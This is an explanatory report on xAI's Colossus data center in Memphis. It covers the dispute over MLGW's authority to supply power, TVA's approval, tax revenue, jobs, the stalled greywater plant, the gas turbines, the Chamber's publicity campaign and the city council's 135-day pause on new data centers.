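On 29 July the Southern Environmental Law Center wrote to TVA's board on behalf of a Memphis coalition made up of Memphis Community Against Pollution; Young, Gifted and Green; and two Sierra Club bodies. The coalition asked the board to deny xAI the 150 megawatts, arguing in part that McGowen had no authority to make the deal alone.

The coalition based its argument on two sections of MLGW's charter. Under section 677, the board of commissioners, not the president, has the authority to build and improve the electric system, including substations. Under section 681, the board makes the contracts to sell electricity, gas and water. The xAI deal involved both kinds of decision, so the coalition concluded that the board had to authorise it.

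It then argued that the council had to approve the deal too. Section 681 requires council approval for contracts that commit MLGW to more than $5,000, and a city law, Ordinance 3054, gives the council a role in contracts to build or buy energy systems. MLGW had told the council committee that upgrading the existing substation would cost $760,000 and building a new one $24 million. Section 677 also requires the council's consent for electricity purchases lasting more than five years, but the coalition did not show that MLGW had made such a purchase for xAI.

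Jennifer Sink (2024), MLGW's general counsel, replied on 1 August that TVA could consider the request without approval from the board or the council. She said the commissioners had already adopted a policy for supplying commercial customers, and MLGW had followed it. This answer is plausible for the board, which could hardly vote on every new connection, but weaker for the council. Sink did not discuss either charter section, the ordinance or the $5,000 threshold.

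MLGW did not seek the council's approval for the substation upgrade, although smaller expenses required it. At the 17 July meeting, MLGW's commissioners approved a $171,000 salary for a safety director and a software contract worth about $150,000, and both still needed the council's approval. The upgrade cost more than four times as much as either. MLGW told MLK50 that the upgrade fell within its existing budget, so it may have believed that the council had already authorised the money, but the salary and the software were presumably budgeted too.

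Published accounts of the dispute mention no ruling on the charter by a court or other official body. A ruling for the coalition would have given the council a vote on the spending and the contract terms, but MLGW's duty to serve might still have prevented a refusal.

### Who would pay for the substations?

The coalition called the arrangement a subsidy, and Sink denied it. MLGW made the dispute more confusing by describing the costs differently each time.

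| Date in 2024 | Source | What MLGW told the public about the costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | Council presentation, quoted by the coalition | MLGW pays the $760,000; xAI builds the $24 million substation and recovers the cost through bill credits |
| 22 July | Statement to MLK50 | The $760,000 is in MLGW's budget, and xAI's bills should more than cover it |
| 23 July | Fact sheet given to the council | No capital cost to MLGW; "the customer is paying for all upgrades" |
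| 1 August | Sink's letter | Ratepayers will not bear the cost; revenue from xAI will offset it |

The fact sheet contradicts the presentation on the $760,000. The other statements are consistent if MLGW paid first and counted on recovering the money from xAI's electricity bills, which it expected to reach $7.5 million a month. At that rate, xAI would pay $760,000 in about three days, although MLGW must pay TVA much of its revenue for the power.

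xAI would pay the $24 million construction cost, and MLGW would reimburse it through a monthly "margin allowance", McGowen told the council committee, according to WREG. MLGW would take ownership of its part of the substation. This arrangement protected customers if xAI left early, assuming the allowance stopped when it left, but MLGW would still give up money it would otherwise have kept. Sink's strongest point was that other customers who needed a larger supply got the same treatment, which makes the allowance a standard benefit rather than a special favour to Musk.

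In its fact sheet, MLGW forecast that the extra sales would add about $500,000 a year to the roughly $60 million it already paid into the city's general fund. A writer at Smart City Memphis thought the fact sheet "read like a sales piece".

Sink also insisted that MLGW had not recruited xAI, saying that was other organisations' job. But McGowen had taken part in the first pitch to Musk, where Townsend handed over to him when the conversation turned to electricity. Fisher, of the Chamber, later told WREG that MLGW's ability to supply electricity had secured the deal.

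### The power supply and TVA's vote

The coalition warned that xAI would take 5% of MLGW's daily load. xAI's 150 megawatts would be 5% of MLGW's usual summer peak of 3,000 megawatts and 7.5% of its usual winter peak of 2,000. Sink called the claim erroneous but gave no other percentage. She objected that MLGW only distributes electricity, and its studies had found that its network could carry the load after some upgrades, including $1.7 million of work on a transmission line.

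Sink was right about MLGW's role, but the coalition was writing to TVA, which generates the power. In October 2023, before xAI approached Memphis, TVA had justified a proposed gas plant there by citing western Tennessee's need for more generating capacity and a more stable grid. Several of its old gas units had failed during a winter storm in December 2022, when TVA imposed rolling blackouts. The coalition estimated that xAI would widen the existing shortfall by nearly half. According to MLK50, Oracle's talks with xAI broke down partly over fears that the site lacked enough power.

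The coalition also demanded an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions before taking them. The coalition argued that approving the supply was such an action, because TVA would have to generate more electricity, and that TVA first had to examine the effects on air, water and nearby Black neighbourhoods. Sink left this to TVA, but urged it to make approval conditional on demand response, under which xAI would use less power when the grid was strained. MLGW had already asked xAI to do this. According to MLGW's slides, such reductions typically last two to four hours and happen a few times a year.

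TVA's board approved the 150 megawatts on 7 November 2024 in Murray, Kentucky, two months after Colossus had started running. According to TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, the conditions were that xAI install large batteries and, once the facility was complete, show that it could cut its load within 30 minutes of a request from TVA (Saad, 2024, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*). In its meeting recap, TVA (2024) mentioned only "a greater than 100-megawatt firm power arrangement", without naming xAI, but TVA's *Approved Resolutions* lists xAI in brackets after CTC Property LLC.

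Several board members asked about the effects on Boxtown and neighbouring Westwood, according to *TVA board votes to serve xAI, but not without questions* (Hardiman, 2024). One of them, Beth Geer, urged TVA to do everything in its power to reduce pollution there. But the board did not commission the study that the coalition had asked for. In *TVA dismisses community concerns, approves power agreement for controversial xAI facility* (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2024), the center's attorney Amanda Garcia accused the board of having "rubberstamped" the request for power.

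"We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes," Lyash told reporters, though TVA could decide when and on what terms. According to Saad, Lyash explained that TVA had to meet its local power companies' needs and could not deny MLGW's request. Sink had told the same board in August that MLGW had made no request. TVA's resolution refers to CTC Property, which fits Sink's account better, but its title does not settle who applied. MLGW believed it could not refuse xAI, and TVA believed the same about MLGW, so the one required vote was only about conditions.

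By May 2025, xAI was receiving all 150 of the approved megawatts and had asked for another 150 at the same site, according to MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025).

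## Have the promises been kept, and has the public gained a say?

xAI has brought Memphis much of the investment that officials promised in the summer of 2024. But the greywater plant is still unfinished, and there is no public count of the people who work at Colossus. Council members learned of xAI's next Memphis data center as late as they had learned of the first, and in October 2026 they voted to hold up new ones for 135 days.

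### Investment, and a new customer

ProPublica reported that by 2025 the Chamber had narrowed its original "multibillion-dollar" estimate to $12 billion. This is a promoter's unaudited figure, but the amount of hardware makes a multibillion-dollar total easy to believe.

In December 2024 the Chamber announced that xAI would expand to at least a million GPUs, ten times the original plan. xAI has made substantial progress towards that number across two data centers. Colossus has more than 220,000 GPUs, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Colossus 2, a newer data center in the Whitehaven neighbourhood of Memphis, is estimated to have more than twice as many, which would bring the total to at least 660,000.

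Some of the money has gone to Mississippi. The power plant for Colossus 2 is in Southaven, just across the state line, where xAI has also bought a warehouse for a third data center, Macrohardrr. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, put the Southaven expansion at more than $20 billion. In the spring of 2025, Bobby White, the Chamber's chief government affairs officer, told Boxtown residents that Memphis had to keep companies like xAI from moving across the state line, and xAI has since expanded in both states.

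Musk had also told investors that Colossus would be used to train Grok, but xAI has moved that work to Colossus 2. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic, a rival AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Memphis sites. The agreement covers about 325,000 GPUs, more than Colossus has, so Anthropic must be renting at least part of Colossus 2. SpaceX could earn more than $40 billion from the deal by May 2029.

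The company's name may also change again. According to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk announced the new name after President Donald Trump urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Jobs

Forecasts in 2024 put employment at about 300, and a year later the Chamber expected 500 high-paying jobs. Published accounts give no actual headcount. The closest evidence is a September 2026 Daily Memphian article, *SpaceXAI posts more than 100 jobs in Memphis area*, but those jobs were vacancies, and some may have been for the newer sites.

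Because xAI took no tax incentives, no agency has to check its job numbers. Even 500 jobs would be fewer than half of the 1,240 that Electrolux promised for the same building, although xAI's investment is about 63 times as large.

### Property taxes

The Chamber forecast that xAI would generate tens of millions of dollars in city and county property taxes in its first year and as much as $100 million in 2026. Incentive deals in Memphis can cut a company's property taxes by as much as 75%, but xAI has no such deal.

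After strong public opposition to xAI, the city passed an ordinance that puts 25% of the property tax from the company's facilities, up to $100 million, into a fund for neighbourhoods within about five miles of two of its sites. One percent is for environmental work. The city collected $3.3 million for the fund in fiscal year 2026, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*.

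There is no published total for the property tax xAI has paid, but the fund allows a rough estimate. If the $3.3 million is a full quarter of the city's revenue from Colossus, the city received about $13 million. The county levies its own tax, so the city and county together could have received the "tens of millions" forecast for the first year. Their combined revenue would have been far below $100 million, but that forecast was for a later year.

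In October 2026 the council planned to divide the fund among nine projects, with $1.4 million for home repairs and other housing help and $500,000 to pay workers to clean up the neighbourhood. Haslam (2026) reported in *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back* that by mid-November the city had set aside $2 million for home repairs alone. Low-income residents can apply for up to $25,000 each. If everyone received the maximum, the money would repair 80 homes.

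The ordinance is the closest thing Memphis has to the community benefits agreement that LaTricea Adams wanted in 2024, but it binds the city and not xAI, which would owe the same tax without it. So Southwest Memphis gets a larger share of the city's revenue, but no new commitment from the company. Separately, xAI has promised to pay for repairs and new athletic fields at four local public schools.

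### The greywater plant

In July 2024, Townsend and MLGW's McGowen both described xAI as "verbally on the hook" for the greywater plant. Pallone recalled the phrase in a letter to Musk (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026). xAI budgeted $80 million for the plant, which would also supply TVA and a nearby steelmaker, and construction began in October 2025, according to Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027*.

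On 4 March 2026 Gwynne Shotwell, a senior SpaceX executive, said at the White House that the company's water recycling would save about 4.7 billion gallons of aquifer water a year. Five weeks later xAI stopped work on the project. The company said on its Memphis X account that the team was "prioritizing other more immediate projects", and Musk wrote that Colossus 2 had to come first. McGowen told the council that he had found out when everyone else did.

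xAI has since given several dates for resuming work:

| Date of statement | Who made it | When work would resume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 April 2026 | Musk, on X | After Colossus 2 was finished and stable |
| Early June 2026 | xAI representatives, to Pallone's staff | August 2026 |
| 23 June 2026 | Young, after meeting xAI's president, Michael Nicolls | By the end of March 2027 |
| September 2026 | xAI, in a letter | January 2027 |

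City officials confirmed the January date in November, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*. The date is at least no longer being pushed back, and xAI has now put it in writing.

McGowen blamed the long wait on staffing. "The engineers here are no longer here," he told the council in June, according to the Memphis Flyer, and he said xAI needed a new team after a restructuring. His explanation shows the weakness of a verbal pledge, which may lapse when the people who made it leave.

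The city's one form of leverage is its right to take back 13 acres near Colossus, which it sold to a SpaceX subsidiary for $820,000 in May 2026, if substantial construction does not begin within a year of the sale. A January start would meet that deadline with about four months to spare. But Tannera George Gibson, the city's chief legal officer, told the council that Memphis could not force xAI to build the plant, and later acknowledged that the city was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership".

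Reclaiming the land might leave Memphis with a half-built plant. Sarah Houston, of Protect Our Aquifer, told the council that finishing it would cost another $100 million, which is more than the original budget for the whole project. The $100 million is less than three days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, so a lack of money probably isn't the reason for the delay.

Council members also learned they had misunderstood who would run the plant. Jerri Green had expected in 2024 that xAI would hand it over to the city, and JB Smiley remembered hearing the same. In June 2026 the city's public works director, Scott Morgan, told them that Memphis lacked the capacity to own or operate it, and Gibson said that xAI was always meant to do so. Smiley replied that the council would have taken a different position had it known, according to the Memphis Flyer.

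Meanwhile, xAI is cooling its machines with drinking water. At its March 2026 rate of about 0.8 million gallons a day, it will use roughly 220 million gallons from the aquifer during a nine-month pause in construction. The water comes from the wellfield where researchers worry about arsenic.

### The turbines that the announcement left out

The Chamber did not mention gas turbines on 5 June 2024. A week later, at least 16 stood beside the factory, with a capacity of 105 megawatts, according to Pallone. They made up for the shortage of capacity at the local substation, and xAI must have arranged for them before the announcement or within days of it. It is unclear whether the Chamber knew about them. They became what local people mainly objected to about the project.

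The county health department let xAI run the turbines without air permits because it considered them exempt as temporary equipment. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which counted 35 turbines from the air in the spring of 2025, argued that this violated the Clean Air Act. In July 2025 the department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines, and the county's air pollution board upheld it after the center appealed. The temporary turbines left Colossus around the time similar ones appeared in Southaven, which is the subject of the main current lawsuit. NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) concerns only the Southaven power plant for Colossus 2. The NAACP sued in April 2026, the Justice Department asked the court in June to dismiss the case, and the court had not resolved it by late summer. Mississippi regulators counted 69 temporary turbines in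 Southaven in July. In November they upheld their own permits for a permanent plant, according to The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*. After connecting to TVA's grid, xAI planned to cut the number of turbines to 21 in early December and 12 by the end of the year, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall*.

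The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) strengthened the critics' legal argument in a January 2026 rule, though too late to affect the temporary turbines at Colossus. The agency stated that it had regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution, which can require an air permit.

### The Chamber's campaign

ProPublica found that the Chamber had managed xAI's public relations in Memphis and assigned five people to a "round-the-clock concierge service" for the company. It had also hosted at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project's benefits, but none open to the public. Beverly Robertson, a former Chamber president, could not recall a comparable effort for any other company, though she noted that Memphis had never attracted one on this scale.

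Residents had one chance to hear from xAI in person, at a health department hearing on the turbines in April 2025. Brent Mayo, an xAI executive, read a statement about meeting the highest emissions standards, then left before the public comments began. Three months later the department granted the permit without publicly explaining why.

In June 2025 the Chamber sent a postcard to homes in at least two neighbourhoods. It carried the logos of nine local, state and federal agencies that the Chamber said had "regulatory oversight and authority" over the supercomputer. Two of them, MLGW and the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation, told reporters that they had no such authority. Five others oversaw matters such as fire safety, zoning or whistleblower complaints. Only the EPA and the county health department had clear responsibility for the effect on residents' air and health,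 which worried residents most.

White, who wrote the text, admitted using the word "regulatory" loosely. He said xAI had not asked for the mailer, and that the Chamber wanted to show the company had consulted others about setting up in Memphis. He also accused activists of misleading people about whether the turbines broke existing rules. Justin J. Pearson, Boxtown's state representative, called the mailer "the red handkerchief of the magician".

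White had a point about consultation, since MLGW and the county's health and planning offices had all dealt with xAI before the announcement. But an agency that has talked to a company may not be able to regulate it, and residents could not tell from the postcard which agency could act on a complaint. The Chamber seems to have recognised this problem, because in a July webinar it showed the same logos but claimed only "oversight of, input from, and/or strategic alignment with" the agencies.

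White also argued that anyone who wanted xAI to behave differently had to change the policies that allowed its behaviour. Marilyn Gooch, whose family has lived in Boxtown for seven generations, had gone to one of his presentations at a church and planned to ask questions. She decided not to after he spent it talking about money.

Access had improved little by the summer of 2026. Houston's group asked Young and Harris for a public meeting about xAI's water use, and the mayor replied that the city would not host one. Across the state line, Southaven alderman William Jerome had signed an NDA a few days before xAI revealed its project there.

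### A fourth data center, and a pause

In late July 2026 Musk announced another data center in Memphis, called Minihard, on land that xAI already owned. Smiley learned about it from social media, according to *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’* (Wittenberg, 2026). Two years earlier, some council members had at least heard about Colossus the night before the announcement.

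Smiley, Green and the council's chairwoman, Jana Swearengen-Washington, proposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. It would block building permits and site plans while the city wrote rules on noise, pollution and distance from homes, but would exempt existing facilities. On 18 August, all 13 council members voted for it on the first of three readings, Word In Black reported. The Chamber urged the council to reject it. Council member Janika White asked whether a moratorium could expose the city to lawsuits, according to the Memphis Flyer.

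The unanimity did not last. Gainor and Reiss (2026) reported in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* that a meeting in early October led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight at City Hall. On 20 October the moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie. By then it had apparently grown to 18 months, although CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026) still called it a one-year measure. The council then voted 7–5 to halt data center approvals for 135 days while it reviewed zoning and other issues. If the halt began that night, it will end in early March 2027.

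Janika White's worry about lawsuits was reasonable, but in the nearest comparable case, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge to Nashville's temporary moratorium, West Kentucky Star reported. The developer plans to file an amended complaint.

Council member Rhonda Logan said the council had no vote on Colossus because of how the Electrolux site was zoned. "The only thing that we can do is land use," she said. New zoning rules could require a public vote on the next data center, but the pause will delay Minihard only if xAI still needs city approvals to build it.
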